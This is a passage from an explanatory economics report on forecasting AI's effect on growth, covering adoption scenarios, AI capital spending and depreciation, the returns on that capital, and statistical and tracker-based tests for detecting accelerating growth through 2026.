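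The calculation starts like Acemoglu's. In the substantial scenario, multiplying labour's 60 percent share of income, the 30 percent of tasks AI can affect, the 40 percent of that work done with AI, and a gain of 0.45 in logarithms gives a productivity gain of about 3 percent. Investment has a larger effect on output. AI makes capital more profitable, so the capital stock ends up 14 percent larger than it would have been without AI, which raises output by about another 5 percent.

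| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks AI can affect in 2030 (14% in mid-2026) | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work done with AI in 2030 (10% in mid-2026) | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity on work done with AI, 2030 | 1.35 times | 1.57 times | 2.2 times |
| Share of AI's work done without a person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| **All tasks done with AI, start of 2028** | **2.2%** | **3.9%** | **7.5%** |
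| **All tasks done with AI, start of 2030** | **4%** | **12%** | **30%** |
| Output in 2030, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Unemployment in 2030 | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

All three scenarios begin in mid-2026 with AI used for 1.4 percent of the economy's tasks, and Korinek and colleagues report that almost all the divergence comes after 2027. In the row for 2028, a new calculation from their published curves, the first two scenarios differ by 1.7 percentage points of tasks. The starting point isn't known much more precisely than that, so it would be hard to tell the two apart before then. One input to it, the 10 percent for current use, is a judgment based on surveys in which 18 percent of firms used AI in late 2025. The right number is lower than 18 because adopters use AI for only some of their work, but it could easily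 be 15, which alone would raise the starting figure by 0.7 points. The extreme scenario separates sooner, and two more years of data might be enough to rule it out or make it look likely.

The activation time is very hard to see in this model because AI helps research only by making the economy larger, which enlarges research budgets. In the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6 percent higher by 2030, because a permanent rise in research takes decades to have its full effect, which would itself be only about 10 percent. Korinek and colleagues call their research effect a lower bound. In their model, discoveries don't help machines take over new tasks or make AI more productive at the tasks it already does, so the feedback that drives the explosive results of Davidson and colleagues can't occur. Any self-improvement has to be entered by hand as a steeper path for AI's gains, so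 someone who expects it to take hold in 2028 can represent that belief but can't use the model to test it.

The same team surveyed 10,980 US adults in August 2026. About a quarter thought AI could already build and maintain a working software product as well as a professional, and 58 percent thought it would be able to by 2030. Opinion split most sharply on scientific discovery at the level of a Nobel prize, which 39 percent expected by 2030 and 40 percent said would never happen. The model translates the survey answers into a median output gain of 8.6 percent by 2030, close to the substantial scenario. The middle half of respondents fell between 3 and 19 percent. Only 3,259 people answered every question needed for this calculation.

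The median respondent expected AI to be more capable than it is in the substantial scenario. This respondent expected AI to handle six of eight tasks by 2030, from routine emails up to the Nobel-level discovery, but expected people to use it for only 40 percent of the work it could do.

### Why adoption lags behind capability

Like Jones and Tonetti, Latham-Proença assumes that firms automate a task once a machine does it more cheaply than a person, but he also counts the costs of getting the machine to work. If AI can do a task but costs eight times as much as the worker, the cost has to halve three times before the firm should switch. That takes nine years if costs halve every three years, and three years if they halve every year. A capability can therefore exist for years before it affects output, and then spread quickly once it is cheap enough.

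Low wages, expensive credit, unreliable electricity and a shortage of engineers all delay the adoption of AI. Latham-Proença assumes that poorer countries adopt it ten years after the leading economies. Recent technologies reached such countries six to eight years after they reached the leaders, and people there then used them less intensively. At the growth rates in his model, a ten-year lag would leave a poor country with about a fifth of the income it would have had by adopting AI immediately. World output would therefore accelerate later than output in the United States.

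Unemployment among displaced workers also delays some of the gains. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed in 2030. If their wages adjusted at once, fewer of them would lose their jobs, and output would be 36.6 percent higher than without AI, instead of 32.4 percent higher.

AI labs face few of these obstacles. They have the chips and engineers, and they could use AI to save on very high wages. This helps explain why Claude takes part in more than 90 percent of Anthropic's research while most firms in the country still don't use AI. Latham-Proença expects AI research and software businesses to change within a few years, and allows roughly another decade for factories, power supplies, regulation and the reorganisation of firms.

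Growth in his 15-year build-up rises most in the second half, so later output is the same as if growth had jumped from 2 to 18 percent about 8.6 years after the first tasks were automated. He would accept a build-up of 5 to 30 years, which puts the equivalent jump 3 to 17 years after that first automation. If the automation began in 2026, the jump would come between 2029 and 2043, a much wider range than the disagreement about when AI began to speed up its own research.

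## What AI capital earns

The largest technology companies are paying for AI long before it has had much effect on the economy. Five of them expected to spend about $755 billion on buildings and equipment in 2026, nearly five times as much as in 2022. Such spending makes sense only if they expect a good return, so economists have tried to infer from it what the companies believe about AI. This is difficult because "the return on AI capital" can mean several things.

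The *required return* is the least that investors will accept for the risk they take. The *expected return* is what they think an investment will earn, and the *earned return* is what it actually earns. Suppose investors in a $100 million data centre require 15 percent a year after depreciation, expect 20 percent, and earn 5 percent. Building it was reasonable given what they believed, but they wouldn't build another. Companies keep building as long as the expected return exceeds the required return, so their spending is evidence about those two returns but not about the earned return, which sets the pace of growth in the two-part model.

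### Why depreciation matters so much

Wachter and Wachter assume that AI capital loses 25 percent of its value each year, compared with 7 percent for other capital. In the two-part model's base case, $100 of servers earns $40 a year, and the owners keep $15 after depreciation at that rate. If the servers earned 10 percent less, or $36, the owners would keep only $11, so a 10 percent error in the gross return becomes a 27 percent error in the net return. Over ten years of full reinvestment, the lower return would leave the stock of AI capital a third smaller.

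An error in the depreciation rate can do even more damage:

| Useful life of the equipment | Yearly depreciation | Net return if the gross return is 40% | Net return if the gross return is 36% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 50% | −10% | −14% |
| 3 years | 33% | 7% | 3% |
| 4 years | 25% | 15% | 11% |
| 6 years | 17% | 23% | 19% |

Companies disagree about how long servers last. Before 2022, large technology firms usually assumed three or four years. Microsoft and Alphabet then switched from four years to six, and Meta moved in stages to five and a half. Amazon also went to six, but in 2025 it returned to five for some of its equipment, citing the faster pace of AI development. Wachter and Wachter calculate that the longer lives cut the four companies' combined reported depreciation by more than $10 billion a year. Their reported profits rose by the same amount, with no change in what the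 servers earned.

Some estimates put the useful life of heavily used AI chips at only two to three years. But about a third of the cost of an AI data centre goes on buildings and power equipment, which last much longer. As an alternative, Wachter and Wachter use an average depreciation rate of 15 percent, which assumes that the buildings and power equipment last 20 years and the computing equipment lasts five.

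### Working backwards from the spending

Jessica Wachter is a finance professor at the Wharton School, and Jonathan Wachter works at the investment firm Point72. Their data cover Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle, which together spent $155 billion in 2022, $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. The 2026 figure, $755 billion, comes mostly from the companies' forecasts. No company had published a figure for 2027, so the Wachters estimate $1,090 billion from signed contracts, leases and recent trends. That would be 3.4 percent of US GDP, more than twice the peak share of telecommunications investment in the late 1990s.

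In their model, the output of the AI sector depends on its capital, K, and its productivity, z:

Y = z^(2/3) × K^(1/3)

Doubling capital without raising productivity increases output by only 26 percent, so each extra dollar of capital earns less than the one before. Companies keep adding capital until the last dollar earns just enough to cover the required return, r, and depreciation, d:

(1/3) × (z/K)^(2/3) = r + d

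Solving for K gives the amount of capital that companies will want:

K = z × [1 / (3 × (r + d))]^(3/2)

At a given required return, desired capital is proportional to productivity. If companies want 2.7 times as much capital as before, they must believe that productivity in the sector has risen 2.7-fold. Wachter and Wachter get that number as follows:

1. They assume that the $155 billion spent in 2022 just replaced equipment that had worn out. At 25 percent depreciation, the companies then owned $620 billion of capital.
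2. Productivity jumps by a factor J shortly before 2024. The companies immediately raise their capital to J times $620 billion, then replace a quarter of it in each of the next three years. Over four years they spend $620 billion × (1.75 × J − 0.75).
3. Actual and projected spending from 2024 to 2027 adds up to $2,452 billion, which makes J equal to 2.69.

The required return cancels out of this calculation because it affects desired capital equally before and after the jump. A fall in the required return would also have made companies want more capital, but the Wachters assume it didn't fall.

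After 2027, the model adds a 50 percent chance of another jump of the same size in 2029, and the same chance in 2030. Wachter and Wachter chose 50 percent, rather than estimating it, because it represents the greatest possible uncertainty about whether a jump will happen.

| Scenario | Probability | Jumps in total | AI sector's share of output | Extra output, compared with no AI boom | Yearly AI investment afterwards |
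|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the boom | – | 0 | 3.1% | – | $155 billion |
| Moderate | 25% | 1 | 8.0% | 5.4% | $441 billion |
| Transformative | 50% | 2 | 19.0% | 19.7% | $1,186 billion |
| "Singularity" | 25% | 3 | 38.7% | 58.2% | $3,192 billion |

Output remains finite in the scenario called "singularity", which adds 6.8 percent a year to ordinary growth over seven years. The sector would still own nearly $13 trillion of capital, enough by the Wachters' conversion to build about 1,000 gigawatts of data centres, or roughly twice the average electricity use of the United States.

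The paper puts extra growth in this scenario at about 40 percentage points in its introduction, but at 58 in its abstract, results table and conclusion. The higher figure is the gain once companies have built all the capital they want. It is consistent with the AI sector's share of output, because if the rest of the economy stays the same size while its share falls from 96.9 to 61.3 percent, total output must have risen by 58 percent. But the last jump arrives only in 2030, and in the version of the model with construction delays, companies close just a third of the gap between their actual and desired capital each year. With those delays, output in 2030 would be about 40 percent higher, and the AI sector would produce about 30 percent of the total. So 40 points is the better figure for 2030, and 58 for some years later. The introduction's 40 might instead be a slip for the sector's 38.7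 percent share.

These shares are broader than the AI share as defined earlier. They cover everything the AI sector produces, including the work of its employees, and the 2022 starting point includes Amazon's warehouses. Capital earns a third of the sector's output in this model. If the other two-thirds all went to employees, the AI share would be 2.7, 6.3 or 12.9 percent in the three scenarios. The actual share would be somewhere between these figures and the published ones, depending on how much of that two-thirds was income from software.

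### How much the inputs matter

The next table shows the sector's share under other assumptions. The two rows with 15 percent depreciation come from Wachter and Wachter, and the other alternatives are new calculations using their equations.

| Assumption | Size of each jump | Moderate | Transformative | "Singularity" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published case | 2.7 | 8% | 19% | 39% |
| Required return of 25% instead of 15%, same productivity | 2.7 | 7% | 17% | 36% |
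| Spending in 2027 no higher than in 2026 | 2.4 | 7% | 16% | 30% |
| Depreciation of 15%, jump unchanged | 2.7 | 10% | 23% | 44% |
| Depreciation of 15%, jump estimated again | 2.2 | 8% | 17% | 31% |
| Half of 2022 spending unrelated to AI | 4.4 | 7% | 23% | 57% |

Wachter and Wachter inferred the size of the productivity jump from spending and depreciation, so when they lower depreciation, the consistent choice is the row that estimates the jump again. The jump is then smaller, and extra output in the top scenario is about 39 percent, compared with 58 percent if the jump stays at 2.7. They prefer to keep it at 2.7 because, they argue, a real change in productivity shouldn't depend on accounting.

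The last row assumes that the unrelated spending continued at its 2022 level. The AI sector then starts at half the size and needs a larger jump to explain the same boom. After one jump it is slightly smaller than in the published case, but after three it is far larger, because the model assumes that every later jump is the same size as the first. The moderate scenario relies on investment data, but the other two rely mostly on this assumption, which nothing in the spending data supports.

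### Required returns and earned returns work differently

With productivity held fixed, output in the Wachters' model is proportional to 1/√(r + d). If the required return r rises from 10 to 25 percent, r + d rises from 35 to 50 percent. Companies then want 41 percent less capital, but output falls by only 16 percent because they give up the least productive capital.

In the two-part model, where owners reinvest what AI capital earns, an annual return of 25 percent instead of 10 has a much larger effect in the opposite direction. After ten years, AI output is 4.5 times what it would be at 10 percent.

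| Net return | AI output if investors require this return (10% case = 100) | AI share after ten years if AI capital earns and reinvests this return |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 15% |
| 15% | 94 | 23% |
| 25% | 84 | 45% |

In the first setting, companies can raise as much money as they want, as long as they offer investors the required return. AI's earnings so far don't limit how much they can build, and growth comes from jumps in productivity. This is a fair description of 2026, when the five companies are paying for data centres with profits from advertising, shopping and software, and increasingly with borrowed money. Meta raised about $30 billion from bonds in November 2025, and Oracle announced a $50 billion financing programme three months later.

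In the second setting, AI capital has to fund its own expansion, and its rate of return doesn't fall as it accumulates. This suits a later period, when AI can replace labour widely and the sector needs more money than outsiders can provide. In the top scenario, AI investment exceeds half of today's total US private fixed investment, so outside money would probably be running short by then. A forecast to 2035 may need the first setting for its early years and the second for its later ones. Using the second from the start would greatly overstate how much AI's growth depends on its current earnings.

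The required return can also change as AI grows. Wachter and Wachter calculate that if AI dominated the economy and investors were moderately averse to risk, safe interest rates would be about half a percentage point higher and the extra return on shares about three percentage points higher. Investors would want that premium because AI shares would pay off best when everyone was already rich and needed the money least.

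### If the companies are wrong

The productivity jump in this model is the one managers must believe in to justify their spending. Wachter and Wachter acknowledge that the managers may be wrong, and compare the risk to the fibre-optic boom of the late 1990s, when companies laid far more cable than customers wanted.

Their equations can be used to estimate how much companies would lose by overestimating the productivity gain. If productivity rose 2.7-fold, the new capital earns 40 percent gross and 15 percent net. If it only doubled, those returns fall to 33 and 8 percent. If it rose by a third, the net return is about zero, and if it didn't rise at all, owners lose 4 percent a year. Companies could be right that AI has made their capital much more productive and still earn about half the return investors require.

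It's hard to check the jump against national productivity figures, because even a real 2.7-fold gain in such a small sector would add only about 5 percent to total output over several years. Recent US productivity growth of about 2.5 percent a year may not be an early sign of the jump. CSIS's *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* argues that the apparent technology boom disappears after adjusting for changes in how intensively firms use their workers and equipment.

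Wachter and Wachter find some reassurance in the history of American railways. Track grew from about 9,000 miles in 1850 to 254,000 in 1916, and companies later abandoned 63 percent of it, but only decades after the boom and largely because of cars. Meanwhile, income per person nearly tripled. The comparison shows that overbuilding something doesn't make it useless. It's weaker evidence about returns, because railways weren't the only cause of that growth and because track, unlike a chip, is still usable if demand takes twenty years to arrive.

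A second problem is that the five companies are competing for many of the same customers. If each expects to win most of the market, together they will build more than the market can use, even if each plan looks reasonable on its own. To address this, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company as if it were the only survivor. The jump needed to justify the spending is large for all five, ranging from 2.0 for Amazon to 6.1 for Oracle.

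This doesn't fully answer the objection. A company that expects to take customers from its rivals will also expect its own capital to earn much more, even if AI adds little to the sector as a whole. Oracle's 6.1 could reflect an expected technological leap, or just an expected jump in its share of the cloud computing market. The Wachters accept that if some of the companies fail, less capital will remain and output will grow less.

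Competition could also keep the owners of AI from earning much of what it adds to the economy. The economist Dean Baker argues in *AI Is Hiding from the Productivity Data* that current share prices are justified only if productivity grows 4 to 5 percent a year and AI companies keep much of the gain. He points out that competition pushed prices down after the internet boom, and most of the benefit went to users. If the same happened with AI, output would rise but the return on AI capital would still disappoint investors.

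Spending could also understate what AI will do. Cautious managers may invest too little, and companies with market power may hold back capacity to keep prices high. In the boom so far, however, plans have grown so quickly that companies seem more likely to be overspending out of overconfidence and rivalry.

### High returns can be a sign of scarcity

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) give a reason not to predict many years of very fast growth by taking a high initial return on AI capital and assuming that owners reinvest it.

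They consider a sudden advance that lets AI do a whole group of new tasks before anyone has built the chips to do them. The first chips earn whatever they save in wages. If hardware that does one person's work costs $15,000, as in Erdil and Besiroglu's estimate, and the work is worth $78,000 a year, the gross return is over 500 percent. At a 40 percent gross return, the same hardware would bring in only $6,000 a year. All new investment goes into chips, and while they are still replacing people, wages fall and other kinds of capital earn more. Once chips do all of the new tasks, additional chips replace no one, and the return on them drops steeply until they earn no more than other capital. From then on, investment is spread across all kinds of capital and wages rise.

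Korinek and Suh say that this adjustment may last a long time. It probably hasn't finished in 2026, since chips and electricity are both hard to get, and further advances could restart it by opening up new tasks. Accumulation removes only the *excess* return, which is what chips earn above other capital. If AI could do all work, the ordinary return could stay high however much capital there was. The adjustment is therefore a reason not to extend today's scarcity prices into the 2030s, but it doesn't rule out rapid growth.

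The scenarios from Anthropic's research institute show the same connection between scarcity and returns for the economy as a whole. Korinek and colleagues ran their extreme scenario with different assumptions about how much extra capital savers supply when its rental price, the gross return, rises by 1 percent:

| Extra capital supplied | Net return in 2030 | Capital stock, compared with no AI | Output, compared with no AI | Average wage, compared with no AI |
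|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.3% | +34% | +21% | −9% |
| 3% (main case) | 8.3% | +56% | +32% | +10% |
| 6% | 7.5% | +67% | +37% | +18% |
| As much as firms want | 6.5% | +82% | +43% | +30% |

AI is equally capable in every row of the table. When capital is scarce, its owners earn the most, but output grows by half as much as it could and the average worker is worse off than without AI. In the bottom row, AI transforms the economy but the net return doesn't change. A high return on AI capital is therefore a good sign for growth only if people can respond by building more of it.

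This check is less informative about chips because the model treats computing and office buildings as a single kind of capital, which loses 5 percent of its value a year. The model also leaves out people's tendency to save less when they expect fast growth, which Korinek and colleagues think could raise the return substantially.

### Capital that outlasts a boom

*Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"* (Caballero, 2026) describes a boom in which share prices are too high and investors lose money when prices fall, but the economy keeps a permanently larger capital stock. People who call AI a bubble, by contrast, usually mean that most of the investment will be wasted.

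Investors in his model overestimate the return on capital by an amount x:

perceived return = earned return + x

Their optimism raises the price of existing capital, which makes it profitable to build more. As the extra return fails to appear, they gradually lower x, which after t years equals x₀/(1 + h × t), where x₀ is the initial error and h is how fast they learn. If investors start out 10 points too optimistic and h is 0.5, they are still 5 points too optimistic after two years and 2 points after eight.

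The economy can settle in either of two states, one with little AI capital and one with a lot. The high-capital state can sustain itself because AI shifts income from workers to the owners of capital, who save more as they get richer. The extra saving lowers the required return, so owners will hold a large stock of capital even though it earns relatively little. But if investors are realistic, an economy that starts with little capital won't reach the high-capital state, because the savings needed to support it don't exist yet.

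A period of excessive optimism can move the economy from the state with less capital to the one with more, if the economy passes the threshold between them before investors learn that they were too optimistic. Prices then fall, but it remains worthwhile to maintain the capital and add to it. If the economy doesn't pass the threshold, prices fall further and the capital stock shrinks back to its starting level. In both cases, wages never drop below their starting level. Investors bear the cost, because they gave up consumption to pay for the boom and then earned less than they expected.

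Caballero chose his numbers to illustrate the mechanism, so the model can't show how close the United States is to such a threshold, or whether one exists. The result depends on rich people saving a rising share of their income and on AI raising their share of total income. The short life of AI capital also matters. At 25 percent annual depreciation, less than a third of the chips' value is left after four years without replacement, compared with about 80 percent for buildings and power lines that lose 5 percent a year. The stock of AI capital lasts only if companies still want to replace the chips after prices have fallen.

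In his model, lasting growth can also occur without high returns. The earned return is low during the boom, when capital is growing fastest, and the required return is lower at the end than at the beginning. Investors could therefore conclude that AI capital was a poor investment even though AI had made the economy permanently richer.

### Accounts and share prices in late 2026

Anthropic released the most detailed recent figures on 2 November 2026, when it updated the filing for its planned share offering. MarketWatch's *Behind Anthropic's 1,127% revenue surge* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $16.95 billion, up 1,127 percent in a year. Most of it came from customers who pay for how much text and other data the models process. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that quarter-on-quarter revenue growth slowed to about 47 percent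 and that the company made an operating loss of $567 million after a profit in the second quarter. Euronews, in *Anthropic swings to loss as massive compute bill looms over IPO* (2026), reports that the company's future spending commitments, mainly for computing, came to $895 billion.

Neither the revenue nor the loss measures the return on AI capital. Revenue is income before costs, and it doesn't show how much capital produced that income. If a company doubles its sales by using twice as many chips, its revenue per chip stays the same.

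The loss is also misleading because Anthropic rents much of its computing from companies that own the data centres, so its largest cost is their income. Anthropic blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. The high prices lowered its profit but raised the chip owners' return, much as Korinek and Suh would expect during a shortage. The rent is evidence of a lasting return only if Anthropic can pay it out of what customers spend. To the extent that Anthropic pays with money from new investors, the chip owners' return depends on those investors' expectations.

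A rough calculation from the Wachters' figures for spending and depreciation puts the capital of the five big companies at about $1.4 trillion at the start of 2027. To earn 15 percent after depreciation, that capital has to bring in around $570 billion a year after electricity, staff and other running costs. Anthropic's revenue, before any costs, was running at $68 billion a year. The gap is narrower than it looks because some of the $1.4 trillion serves advertising, shopping and ordinary cloud computing, but the companies don't publish separate earnings for their AI equipment.

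Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta haven't cut their spending plans. Fortune reported in *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026) that the four companies intended to spend up to $740 billion in 2026. In May, the Wachters had expected them to spend $690 billion. By the Wachters' method, higher spending means that managers believe in a larger productivity gain, but it could equally mean that chips and construction cost more than planned. Meta gave higher component prices as the main reason when it raised its forecast in April.

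Shareholders became less confident over the same months. An index of chip companies fell by a quarter in October and November (24/7 Wall St., *Chip Stocks Just Fell More Than 10% for a Second Straight Month*, December 2026). Reuters reported worries about financing, returns on AI spending, and whether the Democrats' midterm victory would slow data centre construction (*Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day in a year*, November 2026).

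A share price depends on what investors expect a company to earn in future and on the return they require, so a fall can come from either. A standard formula shows how little of a change it takes:

dividend yield = required return − expected growth of dividends

In May 2026, companies in the S&P 500 index paid dividends worth 1.06 percent of their share prices. If prices fell by a quarter and dividends stayed the same, the dividend yield would rise to 1.41 percent. Prices would fall that much if the required return rose by 0.35 percentage points or expected growth fell by the same amount, and no one can estimate either of them that precisely.

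Wachter and Wachter use the same formula for their longest-term forecast. They put the required return on shares at about 8 percent, subtract the dividend yield, and conclude that investors expect dividends to grow by about 7 percent a year indefinitely. From this they derive a 4 percent chance of a new productivity jump in each year after 2030, and long-run economic growth of about 7 percent. But many companies buy back shares, which makes dividends per share grow faster than total profits. The 7 percent growth forecast is therefore probably too high. It is also much less secure than the 2.7-fold jump, which is at least based on money that companies have spent or plan to spend.

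## Which measurements would test exponential growth

Because the AI share of output can't pass 100 percent, it follows an S-shaped curve even when the growth advantage of AI output is constant. A better test of exponential growth uses ln X, the logarithm of the ratio of AI output to other output. On a graph of ln X against time, a straight line means a constant growth advantage, an upward bend means the advantage is growing, and a downward bend means it is shrinking. If the rest of the economy grows at a constant rate, the graph also shows whether AI output itself is growing exponentially, but not why.

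### How long a bend takes to show

To test for a bend, a statistician could fit this curve to yearly figures:

ln X = a + b × t + ½ × c × t²

Here b is the growth advantage at the start, and c is the amount by which it changes each year. Growth is exponential if c is zero. Suppose each yearly figure for ln X has an independent random error with a standard deviation of 0.10, so the measured ratio is typically off by about 10 percent. With n yearly observations, the standard error of c is then:

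0.20 × √(180 / (n × (n² − 1) × (n² − 4)))

With three observations, c is the second year's growth minus the first year's, and its standard error is 24 percentage points. The next table compares the standard error for longer series with the bends that three variants of the two-part model would produce. In the first variant, owners reinvest all the gains from self-improvement. In the second, the self-improvement rate follows the research equation with a gap of 0.39. In the third, the return falls as AI capital accumulates. All figures are in percentage points a year.

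| Yearly observations | Standard error of c | c if owners reinvest all gains | c if self-improvement speeds up | c if the return falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.3 | +4.9 | +0.5 | −1.0 |
| 7 | 2.2 | +5.4 | +0.5 | −0.9 |
| 10 | 0.9 | +6.4 | +0.6 | −0.8 |
| 15 | 0.3 | +8.3 | +0.8 | −0.6 |

After five annual observations, none of these bends is as large as the standard error, so five years of good data wouldn't be enough to tell exponential growth from any of the alternatives. The bend from full reinvestment would usually be detectable after seven or eight observations. The other two are still smaller than the standard error after ten, and take about fifteen to reach twice its size.

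Even this assumes that the statistician knows how large the errors are. If she has to estimate their size from the data, the 95 percent range for c is plus or minus 23 points with five observations and about 2 points with ten. More frequent data would help less than a longer series. Quarterly figures over five years would roughly halve the standard error if their errors were independent, while doubling the number of years would divide it by six.

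Real errors are likely to be correlated, and the harm depends on the kind of correlation. Missing the same tenth of AI output every year does no harm, because it lowers the whole line without bending it. Errors that accumulate do more harm. If statisticians measured each year's growth with an error of 0.10 and added up the growth rates to get ln X, the standard error of c would be 1.3 points after ten observations instead of 0.9, and 0.7 points after fifteen instead of 0.3. An investment boom that lasted a few years and then faded would also look like a downward bend. Errors that follow a curve themselves do the most harm. If a price index missed 5 points of quality improvement in one year, 6 in the next, 7 in the year after and so on, the estimate of c would be one point too low, however long the series.

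No statistical agency publishes the AI share yet. An annual series that began in 2026 would get its tenth observation in 2035, when most of the forecasts it could test would have come true or failed. Economists have therefore looked for signs of acceleration in existing statistics.

### Nordhaus's six tests

Nordhaus, whose working paper appeared in a journal in 2021, proposed six signs that an economy is approaching what he called a singularity, a period of very rapid growth driven by information technology and AI. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) lists them as follows:

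1. Capital can easily replace labour (an elasticity of substitution above 1).
2. Productivity growth is rising.
3. Capital's share of income is rising.
4. The capital stock is rising relative to output, perhaps at an increasing rate.
5. Information capital, such as computers and software, is a rising share of all capital.
6. A rising amount of productivity growth escapes the standard economic accounts.

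Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Robin Hanson noted in *Failed Singularity Model* that the best estimates had the wrong sign for four of the six predictions. Capital's share of income and information capital's share of all capital were rising as predicted, but slowly.

These results are good evidence that growth wasn't already taking off in the 2010s, but much weaker evidence about the 2030s. In the base case, the whole economy grows by only 2.7 percent a year at activation, so an economy could fail most of these tests shortly before AI output began to matter.

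The ratio of capital to output may also be a misleading test. The Stanford lab left it out because the ratio might rise at first, as capital piles up before it can replace enough labour to raise output much, but would probably fall later as each unit of capital produced more and more. In the base case, for example, AI capital grows at 0.15 while its output grows at 0.25, so AI capital per dollar of AI output falls. The lab also left out the first and sixth tests because it couldn't find timely and consistent data for them.

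### Stanford's tracker

The lab, which the economist Erik Brynjolfsson directs, kept the other three tests and added more indicators to make twelve. It launched them in June 2026 as the Takeoff Tracker and soon renamed it the Transformation Tracker. Each month it compares recent US data with what chance variation could produce:

1. It converts each share, s, into ln(s / (1 − s)), the same transformation that turns the AI share into ln X.
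2. It fits a straight trend to data from before 2020, usually starting in 1997, and allows errors to persist from one period to the next.
3. It simulates many possible values for the years after 2019, on the assumption that the series stayed at its 2010 trend level.
4. It compares the average of the latest year of real data with the simulations. A value at or above the 95th percentile is strong evidence of transformation, one from the 80th up to the 95th is mild evidence, and one at or below the 20th is contradictory evidence. Anything else is neutral.

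In June, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab rated two indicators strong, three mild and seven neutral, and saw no decisive evidence of takeoff. By 1 July it had moved real interest rates from neutral to mild:

| Indicator | Rating, 1 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Growth of output | Neutral |
| Growth of total factor productivity | Neutral |
| Growth of labour productivity | Neutral |
| Ten-year real interest rate | Mild |
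| Capital's share of income | Strong |
| Capital's share along the electronics supply chain | Neutral |
| Highest such share in any industry | Neutral |
| Information equipment as a share of business equipment | Mild |
| Software as a share of software and R&D | Mild |
| Software and R&D as a share of business assets | Strong |
| Growth of energy use | Neutral |
| Growth of electricity generation | Mild |

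If nothing had changed since 2010, about 2.4 of the twelve indicators would be in the mild or strong categories by chance. Six are there now, which would happen only about 2 percent of the time if the indicators were independent, but they aren't, since three measure information capital and another two measure energy.

A strong rating also doesn't necessarily show that anything new has happened. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) compares each series with its 2010 level, so a series can earn a strong rating by continuing to rise as it did before modern AI. The lab does this deliberately, to count the persistence of a trend as evidence. It describes both series with strong ratings as continuing their historical upward trends, so neither shows a change. One of the mild ratings is also easy to misread, because information equipment's share of business equipment fell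 from 2000 to 2015 and has only now returned to its level of the early 2000s.

The tracker would probably also be slow to detect growth like that in the base case. Suppose output growth normally averages 2.4 percent a year with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Growth would then have to reach about 4.9 percent to count as strong evidence. In the base case, that happens in the seventh year, when AI already produces 12 percent of output. Even a strong rating would show only that growth was unusually high, not whether the growth rate was still rising.

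### Capital's share and interest rates

Capital's share of income would rise on the way to full automation, but higher profit margins or rents could also raise it without any automation. Nordhaus measured an increase of 0.47 percentage points a year in the period before modern AI. In the first year of the base case, AI adds about 0.4 points, because it gains 0.7 points of output from an economy where capital already earns 40 percent of the income. For the first few years, the effect of AI would be about as large as the earlier trend.

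Capital's share along a whole supply chain is less likely to rise for incidental reasons. The lab calculates the share of a product's price that goes to owners of capital across all stages of production. Suppose a server sells for $100. The company that assembles it spends $70 on parts and splits the remaining $30 equally between wages and the owners. If 60 percent of that $70 eventually goes to capital, capital's share of the server's price is 15 + 42 = 57 percent. Replacing every assembly worker with a robot would raise it to 72 percent. It reaches 100 percent only if no one earns wages anywhere in the chain, and at that point machines could produce more machines without people.

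A high share in electronics would therefore be better evidence for Trammell and Korinek's case of self-reproducing machines than a high share in the whole economy. So far, the share in electronics has been flat or falling slightly, and the highest share in any industry is below its peak from earlier this century. Both results are evidence that automation of chip and server production is not yet far advanced, but they don't rule out rapid automation later.

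Interest rates could rise much earlier, because people who expect to be far richer save less, and borrowers then have to offer higher rates. Automation could also raise rates by making capital more productive. The lab measures real rates with ten-year inflation-protected US government bonds.

How much expected growth raises interest rates depends on how confident people are that it will happen. In a simple model, the real interest rate equals people's impatience plus the growth they expect in their own consumption. If everyone became certain that growth would average 20 percent for the next decade instead of 2 percent, the ten-year rate would rise by 18 percentage points. But if they gave this a 10 percent chance, the rate would rise by only about 0.9 points. A bond's payment is worth little to people who have become rich, so its price today depends mostly on what the payment would be worth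 if growth stayed ordinary. Government borrowing or a change in monetary policy could easily move rates by as much. Present rates are therefore evidence that investors aren't confident of explosive growth in the next ten years, but the rates are fairly consistent with investors giving it a modest probability.

### Two readings of productivity growth

Brynjolfsson estimates that US productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, nearly twice its average over the previous decade (Fortune 2026). He reads this as the start of a "harvest phase" in which earlier investment in AI begins to raise output. But his lab still rates labour productivity as neutral, because productivity shows no break from recent levels and a single good year isn't unusual enough to change that.

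In *AI as an Innovation in the Method of Innovation*, Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2025) measure what software contributes to growth and find an earlier effect. US labour productivity grew by 2.0 percent a year from 2017 to 2024, up from 0.8 percent in the previous five years. They attribute half of the 2.0 percent, and half of the increase from 0.8 percent, to making and using software. They argue that AI therefore already shows up in the official figures.

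Their evidence supports an important role for software but is much weaker on AI, because their figures cover all software and most of the period came before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. They expect AI to add as much as 1 percentage point a year to US productivity growth in the long run. That is close to the top of the range that Cunningham attributes to most economists, and far below explosive growth. The Federal Reserve (2026) found in July that total output and employment showed limited signs of a broad transformation, and that the real effects were concentrated in certain parts of the economy.

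### Data that would separate the views

Measuring the assumptions directly could settle some of these disputes sooner than waiting for a bend in ln X. Companies already hold most of the necessary data:

| Assumption | Missing measurement | Who could supply it | Result that would count against rapid or accelerating growth | Result that would count against slow growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-improvement rate | Research spending on people, experiments and AI inference; trials of successive models | AI labs | Each new model adds much less to research than acceleration requires | The gain from each new model stays above the requirement |
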